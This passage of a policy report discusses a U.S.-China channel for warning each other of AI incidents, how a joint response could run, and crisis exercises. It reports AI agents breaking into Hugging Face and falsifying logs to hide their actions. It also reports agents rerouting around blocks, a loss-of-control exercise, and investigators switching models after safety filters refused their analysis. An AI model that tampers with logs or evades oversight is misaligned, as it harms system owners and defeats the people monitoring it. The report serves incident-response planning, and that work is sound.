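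The explanations call for different remedies. Asking a Chinese duty officer only to confirm that a message had arrived might have helped in 2001, because the officer would not have needed to wait for the leadership. It would have made no difference in 2023, when Beijing understood the request and turned it down.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep discussing shared risks if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in the talks. They propose a similar AI dialogue that would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents.

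China called off the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. Regular meetings are therefore not a reliable way to keep governments in contact during a serious dispute. Members of an AI dialogue should agree from the start that the incident line will stay open even if a meeting is cancelled.

### The UN directory of cyber contacts

Governments that distrust each other already share a contact list for cyber incidents. They agreed on its terms by consensus at the United Nations in 2023, while Russia was at war with Ukraine, and the UN opened the list in May 2024. Each government can name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. More than 100 governments have taken part, and the UN's disarmament office sends test messages to check that the contacts respond.

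Rivals could accept the directory because taking part is voluntary and naming a contact concedes nothing about who attacks whom. The lack of obligations also makes it a weak warning system, since no government has to answer a request or share what it knows. No public evidence shows that the directory has ever calmed a serious dispute between major powers. Washington and Beijing could still use it as a fallback if their own line failed, and they could copy its practice of naming separate diplomatic and technical contacts.

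### Who answers, and what they must do

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society describes the Geneva channel as staffed by generalists, and gives this as the main reason it did not survive the change of American president. The two accounts differ on how expert the Americans were, but both conclude that the new talks need people with technical knowledge and people with political authority.

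Neither government has a well-suited office with both political influence and technical expertise. The Asia Society notes that Bessent has the president's confidence but that the Treasury has a small team and little experience with AI. The American AI standards center knows most about testing models but has no power over their release. The National Security Agency has both influence and expertise, but it is mainly an intelligence agency, so the Asia Society doubts that it belongs in the first rounds of talks. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety bodies.

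A single political line would make every alert an event for ministers, and many minor incidents would go unreported as a result. A purely technical line could not stop a government that was preparing to retaliate. The channel therefore needs several levels, as in this illustration:

| Level | Who answers | What it handles | Time to acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty office | Technical staff, at any hour | All alerts, questions and test messages | 30 minutes |
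| Senior officials | One named official on each side, and a deputy | Suspected attacks, disputed facts and requests for action | 2 hours |
| Leaders | The two presidents' offices | Threats to nuclear command or a risk of armed retaliation | At once |

Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. National cyber emergency teams would be plausible duty offices for the warning channel, since they already handle network addresses and logs every day.

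An acknowledgement should mean only that a person has read the message, so that Chinese staff could send one without committing their government to anything. If no acknowledgement came within 30 minutes, the sender would try the next level and then the embassy. The sender should also keep a record as evidence that it tried to give a warning.

Messages should be in writing, as they were on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Writing is now also safer because AI can imitate an official's voice well enough to fool a tired colleague, which makes a phone call poor proof of identity. Each side could sign its messages digitally, with keys that its diplomats had handed over in person. The equipment should also be separate from ordinary office networks, because governments would most need the line when an AI agent might be inside those networks.

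A company's first report already contains most of what an alert needs. The two governments would add a field that marks the message as a test, an alert, a question, a reply or a correction. They should also agree in advance on translations of the important words, including each side's preferred name for the technology. For example, "stopped" could mean that someone has ended the task or that no copy of the agent is running anywhere, and confusing the two could be dangerous.

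A government that finds an unknown agent in its network needs to be able to ask whose it is. The other side should be able to answer that the agent is theirs, that it isn't, or that they don't know yet. An official who has to answer yes or no will tend to say no, and in a case like the Medicare breach would have to retract that answer weeks later.

Daily test messages would show whether the line works at night and during public holidays. Each side should sometimes start the test, so that both practice sending and answering.

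Keeping the line open when relations worsen is harder, because no rule can force a government to answer. The channel came out of trade negotiations, and Bessent and He lead both those negotiations and the AI dialogue. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the people responsible for the channel would also be fighting over tariffs.

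China may also be more inclined to suspend contact. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 AI talks as part of its effort to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised security and technology matter. Cancelling talks meant to improve relations is a natural way to show displeasure. The two governments could reduce the temptation by describing the duty office as a technical service, separate from the dialogue, and by requiring 90 days' notice before either side closes it. Neither could enforce the notice requirement, but a government that broke it would at least have to do so openly.

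There is modest evidence that the talks can survive some strain. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead days after Washington tightened its rules on access to advanced chips, but the new rules did not require anyone to answer an alert.

### Why a rival might not believe a warning

People in both China and the United States see the danger of misreading an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily interpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

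A government's claim that an intrusion was accidental is weak evidence, because a guilty government would say the same. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30 per cent chance that the American government deliberately sent an AI agent into a ministry's server. They also think an innocent American government would send a warning 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one 8 per cent. A warning should then lower their estimate of guilt to about 4 per cent. If guilty governments sent warnings as often as innocent ones, the estimate would stay at 30 per cent.

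An alert is more credible if it would cost a spy something to send it. The best way to achieve this is to give the receiver what it needs to find the agent and remove it:

- the network addresses the agent came from, and the times it connected
- the accounts it used
- the names and digital fingerprints of any files it left behind
- the flaw it used to get in

The receiver can check each item on the list against its own records without seeing the model or its training data. A spy who sent an honest list would lose access to the server. The list does not prove good faith, because an intelligence service could give up one way in and keep another, or send the alert after copying everything it wanted. But it does make a false warning less worthwhile, and removing the agent helps the receiver whatever the sender's motive.

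The receiver also has reasons for caution. A file from a rival might contain hostile code, so alerts should be plain text that staff can read without running anything. A detailed reply would also show the sender which systems the receiver can monitor. The receiver should therefore be free to search privately and should only have to confirm that it received the alert.

Logs are useful for showing why the agent was there, but they have a weakness peculiar to AI incidents, which is that the agent itself may have falsified them. According to VOA, Reuters reported that the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions this way. If an agent altered a log before the company took the log's digital fingerprint, the fingerprint would still match, and an honest company could unknowingly send a false account. Records the agent could not reach, such as the cloud provider's,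 are better evidence.

The sender also has reason to fear that the receiver will publish its message as a confession, use it to justify sanctions or study it for clues about an unreleased model. Both sides could promise to use alerts only to deal with the incident and never to treat them as admissions of responsibility. Neither promise would bind an intelligence service in practice, so the sender should assume that spies will read everything it sends. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

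### When it pays to warn

A government that discovers an accident by one of its companies can compare the risk of being mistaken for an attacker with the cost of speaking up. It gains by sending a warning if

(S − W) × E > D

where S is the chance that the other side will take it for an attacker if it stays silent, W is that chance if it warns, E is the cost of the escalation that would follow, and D is the cost of disclosure. S combines the chance that the victim notices the intrusion with the chance that it then suspects an attack. A warning makes it certain that the victim knows.

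The numbers below are illustrative. Escalation costs $5 billion in every row, and for simplicity the chance that the other side retaliates equals its level of suspicion.

| Situation | S | W | Expected saving from a warning | D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The victim has a 40% chance of noticing, and then a 30% chance of suspecting an attack | 12% | 4% | $400 million | $150 million | Warn |
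| 2. The victim has only a 10% chance of noticing | 3% | 4% | −$50 million | $150 million | Stay silent |
| 3. As in row 2, but the alert is shorter and easier to check | 3% | 2% | $50 million | $60 million | Stay silent, narrowly |
| 4. As in row 3, but a silent government faces a 40% chance of suspicion if the victim notices | 4% | 2% | $100 million | $60 million | Warn |

In the first row, a warning is worthwhile as long as escalation would cost more than about $1.9 billion. In the second, silence has the lower expected cost because a warning would reveal an intrusion that the victim would probably never have found. The more escalation would cost, the more a warning adds to the expected cost in that row. If escalation cost $50 billion, the warning would add $500 million. The second row is realistic, since Australia noticed nothing in its Medicare portal for 12 weeks.

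Better design can change the result. In the third row, the receiver can check the details of a warning, which halves the suspicion that remains afterwards. The warning also leaves out almost everything about the model, which makes disclosure less damaging. These changes are nearly enough to make warning the better choice. In the fourth row, the two sides also have a working channel, so a government that knew of the accident and didn't use the channel looks more guilty when the truth comes out. The government now does better to warn, even though the chance that the victim notices is still only 10 per cent.

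Outside researchers and employees who report problems also give governments a reason to warn, because they make it more likely that the victim will find out. If the chance of discovery in the second row rose from 10 to 25 per cent, S would be 7.5 per cent and a warning would be worthwhile even with the longer, more expensive alert. Governments that want rivals to be candid therefore have a reason to protect people who expose accidents at home.

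The fourth row works only if the other side can distinguish a government that hid an accident from one that had not heard about it. Every alert should include when the company noticed the incident and when its government learned of it. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a company that failed to report an incident could make its government look dishonest.

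No government will calculate its choice like this. Officials also care about embarrassment, the next election and whether the other side returned the favour last time. The formula leaves out the benefit to the victim and gives little guidance on stolen weights, where the sender does not risk looking like an attacker. Still, it shows that appeals to trust are less useful than a short form, evidence that the receiver can check and a real chance that secrets will come out.

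### Whether the channel is only a symbol

The record of hotlines between the United States and China supports the sceptics. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few American calls on an existing hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In 2015 the two countries also agreed on a hotline for problems in their cooperation against cybercrime, but the high-level talks that went with it lapsed within a few years. Leaders like to announce channels because doing so takes little effort and sounds responsible, and nobody finds out whether the channels work until something goes wrong.

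Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. But he told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reported. The limit he describes is a stronger argument against a treaty than against a duty office, which would not require either side to slow its AI development.

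MacCarthy and Schonander were sceptical for a different reason. In July they argued that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than the next phase of talks could reasonably deliver. They wanted experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining, and to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. The two governments agreed on a channel ten weeks later, so that part of the forecast was too cautious, but they have not published any red lines. Regular contact between experts may also be the best preparation for using the channel, since people are more likely to believe a warning from someone whose work they know.

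Political support for the channel may also be fragile. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI gives him more freedom to approve such talks, according to The Straits Times. If Chinese models caught up, that freedom might shrink just as incidents became more dangerous to both sides.

A warning channel needs very little goodwill, which is the best reply to the sceptics. An expert interviewed in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that the unofficial AI talks between Brookings and Tsinghua rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other in 1967 or in 2024, but both times the sender had a strong reason to prevent a particular misunderstanding, and people were watching the line at the other end. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level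 contact as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Governments can tell whether the channel is more than a symbol from small things, such as whether both sides name a duty office, answer test messages and use the line for something minor. The agents on Tencent's cloud that called themselves Claude would have been a good first case. Chinese officials could have asked whether Anthropic was running them, and American officials could have checked with the company and replied within a day. Neither side would have given up much through an honest answer, and both would have learned whether anyone was staffing the channel.

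## Carrying out a joint response, from first hours to stand-down

Once a member activates a response, each government involved has to decide what to do. Governments own few of the systems concerned, so they mostly have to get companies to act. The table lists seven measures, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Measure | Who has the power | How fast it works | What it costs the member |
|---|---|---|---|
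| Preserve evidence | AI companies and cloud providers, and usually police or courts can compel them | Minutes to hours | Storage, and records that may later embarrass it |
| Share technical indicators, such as network addresses and file fingerprints | The victim, or the government of the company involved | Minutes to hours | Others learn what its defenders can detect |
| Issue a common public statement | Leaders or foreign ministries | Hours to days | It may have to correct the statement |
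| Fix the exploited flaw | The software's maker writes the fix, and each system's owner installs it | Days to months | Services stop during the repair |
| Suspend accounts | The AI company, under its terms of use | Minutes, once it finds the right account | Innocent customers may lose access |
| Stop workloads, the programs running on rented computers | The cloud provider under its contract, or the host government if its law allows | Minutes to hours, once someone identifies them | Other services on the same machines may stop |
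| Withdraw a model | The developer, or its government | Hours | Everyone who relies on the model loses it |

Members should preserve evidence before doing anything else, because switching off a server erases the contents of its memory. In July 2026 OpenAI kept copies of files that its agents had stored in an outside account. The files included login details for Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems. These details linked two investigations that had started separately. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data quickly, but China does not belong to it, so an AI arrangement would need its own promise to preserve data.

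Investigators also need AI tools that will analyze the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff gave the attackers' commands to leading commercial models for analysis, safety filters blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. AI companies could avoid this problem by approving national response teams in advance.

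### Who can order a shutdown

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can get a model withdrawn. Officials contacted Anthropic at 1pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to remove its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to an Axios report relayed in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). A letter followed at 5.21pm. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic, and did not specify the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

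Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government used export controls. This required no new law or court case, but the order, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from informationmatters, reports that customers got the service back on 1 July and points out that a British hospital relying on Claude would have had no way to appeal in Britain. Export controls therefore work quickly, but they are too blunt for most incidents.

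A more precise power would let officials cut off one customer without cutting off everyone. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill that has not become law, would require companies to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, as well as all access to a model. In Britain, MPs have proposed a last-resort power to shut down AI systems and data centres. Computer Weekly reports that data centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises, and that the government would have to give them as much notice as possible and a chance to object. The government had not endorsed the plan when MPs proposed it, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*.

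China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, from prevention to reconstruction, and Zhang and colleagues report that the 2025 guidelines for generative AI services use the same phases. Chinese authorities also have broad powers over companies and networks, so Beijing is more likely to lose time deciding which ministry should act than looking for a legal basis.

### How the WannaCry attack slowed down

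WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. On Friday 12 May 2017 WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

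The attack began that morning. NHS England declared a major incident at 4pm and took over coordination at 6.45pm. The health department had a plan but had never tested it locally, so hospitals reported the attack to various bodies, including the local police. Many could not use email, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

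A private researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the attack that evening. He saw that the program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and registered it. Any copy that then got a reply from the address stopped before locking the computer's files. Microsoft also released fixes for old, unsupported versions of Windows. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how private companies led the early response in Britain together with the new National Cyber Security Centre, and shared information informally but effectively. They put the cost at £92 million for the NHS and about $8 billion worldwide.

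Computer emergency teams, which help organisations in their countries deal with cyberattacks, could work on the problem without agreeing on who was to blame. The EU's teams used their joint procedures for the first time. Many national teams, including those of the United States and China, belong to a worldwide association called FIRST. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams had agreed in 2011 to work together on serious incidents, and kept meeting while China and Japan were quarrelling over islands in the East China Sea.

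Three days after the WannaCry attack, President Vladimir Putin blamed American intelligence, because the attackers had used a leaked tool linked to the National Security Agency. The victims included Russian government systems, and the registered address protected computers in Russia as it did in Britain. The case is good evidence that technical work can continue during a political quarrel. It is weak evidence that rivals will share sensitive information, because it is unclear how much American, Russian and Chinese teams told each other that weekend. Technical networks can also split. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and in 2022 it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

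Attributing the WannaCry attack took months. In October 2017 a British minister, Ben Wallace, said the government was "as sure as possible" that North Korea was responsible, according to Crisis Response Journal's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. The White House publicly blamed North Korea on 18 December, as Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017) reported. The Hill's *WH* lists Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and Microsoft among those that agreed with the attribution. By then Microsoft, Facebook and other companies had acted to disrupt North Korean hackers who were still infecting computers, according to The Washington Times (2017).

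AI agents would be harder to stop than WannaCry. Every copy of the original WannaCry program checked the same address, so registering that address stopped it almost everywhere. Agents can look for another route when something blocks them, as they did in the Medicare portal, and members may have to find and stop them one group at a time.

### A small core and a menu

Wilkinson and colleagues say that WannaCry led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. A response arrangement could fill part of that gap without giving anyone the power to command members. In this illustration, all members accept four duties in advance:

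- tell the companies concerned to preserve evidence
- give affected members the technical indicators they need to find and remove the agents
- say within six hours which other measures they will take and which they decline
- warn the other members before publicly blaming anyone

Everything else in the table of measures is optional. A request should name one measure, its target and its duration. A member can accept, accept in part, decline or ask for more time, without giving a reason. This lets one government suspend an account while another only signs the public statement.

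The core's main weakness is that it does not require anyone to stop an agent. Members could add a fifth duty requiring the government to make sure a company stops its agent, but only after the company confirms that the agent has entered a hospital or another essential service without permission. This should be easier to accept than a general duty to shut systems down, because the company would already have admitted the problem.

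### When the host has not joined

A menu of response measures is of little use if the only government able to carry out one of them is absent. Whether the other governments can respond without it depends on who controls the model and who controls the servers.

| How the agents get their model | Servers in a member country | Servers in an absent country |
|---|---|---|
| From a member's AI company, over the internet | The AI company or the host can stop them | The AI company can cut off the model, though programs the agents have installed may keep running |
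| From a copy of the weights on the rented servers | The host or its cloud provider can stop them | Members can block traffic, warn victims and ask the host for help |

The last case is the serious one. Members can block the servers' addresses, but the agents may move to new ones. If the data centre belongs to an American or Chinese cloud company, its head office may be able to stop the workload from abroad. Otherwise, the response depends on the host government. Members should let it take part in a single response without joining the arrangement, since it may be willing to help a hospital but not to sign anything. If it refuses, the victim may be tempted to attack the servers itself, which could start the kind of conflict the arrangement is meant to prevent.

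Even a cooperative host may control only part of the system. A-Team Insight notes that modern AI applications can be spread over several cloud regions, model providers and other services.

### A hypothetical response over 72 hours

In this hypothetical case, a small company rents servers in Malaysia and runs AI agents on an American company's model to collect figures on hospital waiting times. The agents get into the patient-record systems of 11 hospitals in Sichuan, China, and freeze them with repeated queries. China, the United States and Malaysia are all members. Times are Beijing time, which is the same as Malaysia's and 12 hours ahead of Washington's in summer.

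| Time | What happens | Decision or message | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Tuesday 01:00 | Records freeze, and staff switch to paper | Hospitals call the national cyber emergency team | Each hospital treats it as an ordinary fault |
| Hour 3, 04:00 | The team traces the commands to 14 addresses in Malaysia and finds signs of an American model | China asks both governments, "Are these agents yours, and are they still running?" | Officials wait for their leaders' permission to ask |
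| Hour 5, 06:00 | Ambulances start going to other hospitals | China activates a response, and the other two tell the companies to preserve evidence | The company stops renting a server, and the provider erases it |
| Hour 7, 08:00 | The AI company matches the times and addresses to one customer | It suspends the account, and Washington replies, "Model access stopped at 08:10. Cause unknown." | The customer bought access through a reseller, which hides its identity |
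| Hour 10, 11:00 | Two hospitals are still under attack, because some agents have switched to an open-weight model on the rented servers | Malaysia has the provider copy the servers' memory and then disconnect them | The provider asks for a court order, or a clinic uses the same machines |
| Hour 14, 15:00 | News of the attack leaks | The three governments publish the known facts and say that the cause is under investigation | A minister has already called it an American attack |
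| Hour 26, Wednesday 03:00 | China asks for the model's withdrawal worldwide | Washington declines, but the company blocks similar activity for all customers | Beijing takes the refusal as proof of bad faith |
| Hour 44, 21:00 | A program the agents left behind starts up in a country that has not joined | Malaysia's emergency team contacts its counterpart there, which gets the program stopped five hours later | Nobody answers, or the host wants something in return |
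| Hour 72, Friday 01:00 | All 11 hospitals are working, and six have installed a fix | The members keep the response open and ease some restrictions | They declare success and stop looking |

Suspending the account by hour 7 is plausible but optimistic. In an incident involving OpenAI's own agents, a security tool raised an alert on 19 July 2026. OpenAI staff found the connection with Hugging Face the next day, but did not report that all workloads using that family of models had been shut down until 23 July. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and is still developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company. A customer's account should be easier to suspend, provided the victim has recorded accurate times.

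The refusal at hour 26 shows how opt-in works in practice. Hospitals elsewhere might have depended on the model, and withdrawing it would not have stopped the agents that had switched to another one. China still got the narrower block. If the United States had also refused to suspend the account, the arrangement would have achieved little beyond an exchange of messages.

If Malaysia had not been a member, the second group of agents could have run for days. The hospitals could have blocked the 14 addresses and disconnected their records, but that would have prolonged the disruption for patients.

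### What a response cannot undo

No government can recall copied model weights. A developer can lock its own copies, replace stolen passwords and watch for signs of the model elsewhere, but it cannot delete a file from a computer it doesn't control. Even finding every copy inside one company is difficult. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same model family still running, six days after it reported the others shut down. After a theft, members can fix the flaws that the stolen copies might exploit, which makes the copies harder to use, and ask cloud providers to watch for the copies.

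Shutting down a service can do more harm than the incident. The WannaCry ransomware locked 34 NHS trusts out of devices, and another 46 reported disruption though they weren't counted as infected. Many of those 46 had turned off email and other systems themselves because central advice hadn't reached them in time. Before members ask for a shutdown, they should find out which hospitals, banks and emergency services use the system and, if the danger allows it, give those users time to switch to an alternative.

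A response will often end before anyone knows who was responsible. Members can still stop an agent and fix a flaw, but they have no sound basis for sanctions or retaliation. They should therefore limit a common statement to facts they can confirm, such as which services have stopped and when the next update will come. They should also admit that the cause is unknown, since silence would leave room for rumours.

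Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors were still renewing it in 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare powers to demand data and restrict AI systems temporarily, subject to courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency. Each restriction should also expire after 72 hours unless a named official renews it. A government could keep renewing it, but the official would have to give a reason each time.

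### The tools that exist now

In March 2026 Chatham House said that governing AI may require technical capabilities that did not yet exist at scale. It recommended work in six areas, and by December companies had at least partial versions of three:

- **Shutdown controls.** Anthropic could withdraw two models within hours, but OpenAI was still building its company-wide tool.
- **Forensics.** Hugging Face reconstructed its attackers' actions quickly but could not identify their model.
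- **Monitoring.** OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Governments have no comparable view of what happens inside companies.

The other three areas are rapid-response teams, ways for outsiders to gain access and verify what they are told, and investment in technology such as chips that report how they are used. National cyber teams can respond to AI incidents, but no standing international team for such incidents includes both the United States and China. The two governments also have no agreed way to inspect each other's systems, and chips that report their use are not yet widespread.

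The missing tools limit the optional actions on the menu more than the core ones. Members can already preserve evidence and exchange network addresses, but few could prove to a rival that every copy of an agent had stopped.

### Ending the response and agreeing on what happened

A response needs a clear end, or restrictions will drift on and duty officers will stop treating activation as urgent. Members could stand down when they have met four conditions:

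- Nobody has found new activity by the agents for seven days.
- The owners of the affected systems have fixed the flaw or disconnected what they cannot fix.
- Companies have cancelled the passwords and keys that the agents obtained.
- A named body has taken over each remaining task, such as restoring damaged records.

The seven-day period is a judgement, based partly on the six-day gap before OpenAI found its last running model. In the Sichuan case, the last known activity came at hour 49, so the earliest stand-down would be nine days after the attack began. Members need not keep every restriction until then. For example, they could restore a customer's access once the company had found the fault, and continue to watch for new activity.

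Copied weights need a different stand-down rule, because members could wait for years without knowing whether anyone still had a copy. Members should end the joint response once they have warned likely victims and fixed the known flaws, and leave the search for copies to police and cyber agencies. Any member could activate a new response if the copies appeared in another attack.

The government that activated the response should propose the stand-down, and the other participants should have a day to object with evidence. Any member could end its own measures sooner, but it should warn the others first. A hospital that had reconnected its systems because of a block abroad would need to know before the block ended.

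Members should then write a joint account of what happened. International rules on air accidents offer a useful model. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish the final one within a year. Other countries involved can comment on the draft and have any rejected comments attached to the report. Rivals could accept a report with their objections attached more easily than a single agreed verdict.

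The account should give the time of each message and measure, explain which measures worked, and list the requests that members declined. It can leave the question of who was responsible to a separate inquiry. The National Audit Office published its report on WannaCry in October 2017, before the American government had publicly blamed anyone. Without identifying the attacker, the report explained why hospitals had been vulnerable and who should have led the response. After the Sichuan case, China and the United States could likewise sign the same timeline and attach opposing views on whether the model should have stayed online.

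## Testing the arrangement before a crisis

In the hypothetical attack on the Sichuan hospitals, officials in three countries found the right office, understood one another's messages and acted within hours. Members cannot know whether their own staff would do the same until they test them. The first tests should come early enough for members to consider the results before deciding on renewal.

### Four kinds of test

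| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact check | One duty office sends another a test message to acknowledge | Whether the line works and somebody is watching it | Whether that person knows what to do next |
| Tabletop exercise | A facilitator describes a crisis to officials in a room, who explain what they would do | Missing plans, unclear powers and disputes over what words mean | Whether they would act as they say, and how fast |
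| Unannounced drill | Duty staff get a realistic alert when they don't expect one and follow their normal procedure | Real response times, and whether an alert reaches the right people | How ministers would decide under political pressure |
| Full simulation | Governments, companies and system owners work through a crisis for a day or more, using the real channels | Where the whole process breaks down | Whether governments would be candid with real secrets at stake |

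Tabletop exercises are cheap and popular, but easy to waste. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, the security researcher Brian Donohue warns that teams without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The article recommends choosing measures of success beforehand and adding realistic obstacles, such as a senior manager stuck in a lift. An AI exercise could likewise be run without the one official everyone expects to make the decisions.

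Contact checks can give false comfort because they test only one step. News of an incident has to pass through about five steps, from the company's staff to the owner of the affected system. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time. Some drills should therefore start inside a company. OpenAI already runs its own preparedness exercises, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. A government could ask to receive the mock report from one of them.

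Staff may mistake an unannounced drill for a real incident. In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the public of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Both sides should mark every message in an AI drill as a test, and either should be able to stop the drill with one agreed word if a real incident begins.

### AI crisis exercises in 2025 and 2026

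The exercises that came closest to testing a response arrangement took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, ran them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

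In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The ministers lost most of their influence over the attacks because they could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

The officials had no agreed thresholds, so they stalled early while they debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also considered whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and participants wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly.

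This is useful evidence that thresholds and contacts need to be settled in advance, though it comes from at most 60 people in three allied countries. Some of the difficulties also came from the script, in which a government had paid for the model and so found it harder to act against the developer.

RAND has run a much larger series in the United States. By October 2025 its staff had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven. Sessions last two hours and typically simulate a meeting of the president's senior security advisers. The scenarios vary widely:

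- **A robot insurgency.** Participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report.
- **A biological crisis involving AI.** The capabilities proposed in Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and earlier warning of outbreaks.
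- **Foreign-backed unrest.** In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond, and that the United States and its allies lacked ways to do so together.

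RAND also held 26 games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another American exercise, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. A duty officer would face a similar situation. But when China appears in such games, Americans decide what it does, so the games cannot show how Chinese officials would interpret an American alert.

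Chinese teams take part in technical drills with their neighbours. APCERT, the Asia-Pacific association of cyber emergency teams, ran a drill based on a scenario in which generative AI had unintentionally produced malicious code. TWCERT/CC, Taiwan's team, reports that 24 teams from 18 economies took part, including teams from China and Taiwan. It also reports that both took part in a later drill, which included no American team. These drills don't test whether political leaders would believe a warning.

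There is no public record of American and Chinese officials practising together for a frontier AI incident in 2025 or 2026. The nearest precedent comes from unofficial talks on military AI between former officials and experts with close government ties. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play in which a faulty algorithm caused one invented country's weapon to hit another's plane and kill the pilot. Participants quickly saw that, in a tense period, "nobody's going to believe either side" that calls such a death an accident. According to a former American official, whose recollection the Chinese side may not share, this persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss testing standards as well as broad principles.

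In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS called for joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Neither the Chinese nor the US government has announced one.

### How 24 countries compare

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's November 2026 assessment of 24 countries also covers emergencies. Seven had "relatively stable arrangements" for warning others of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. About 40 per cent had such arrangements for responding to incidents, compared with two-thirds for monitoring risks.

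To reach that level on cross-border cooperation, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024. It must also have either signed an agreement to share information about AI risks or issued joint safety guidance with a foreign body. For incident response, it needs an emergency plan that covers AI and a record of an exercise or a real response. It also needs evidence of coordination between agencies, a later review, or a recovery.

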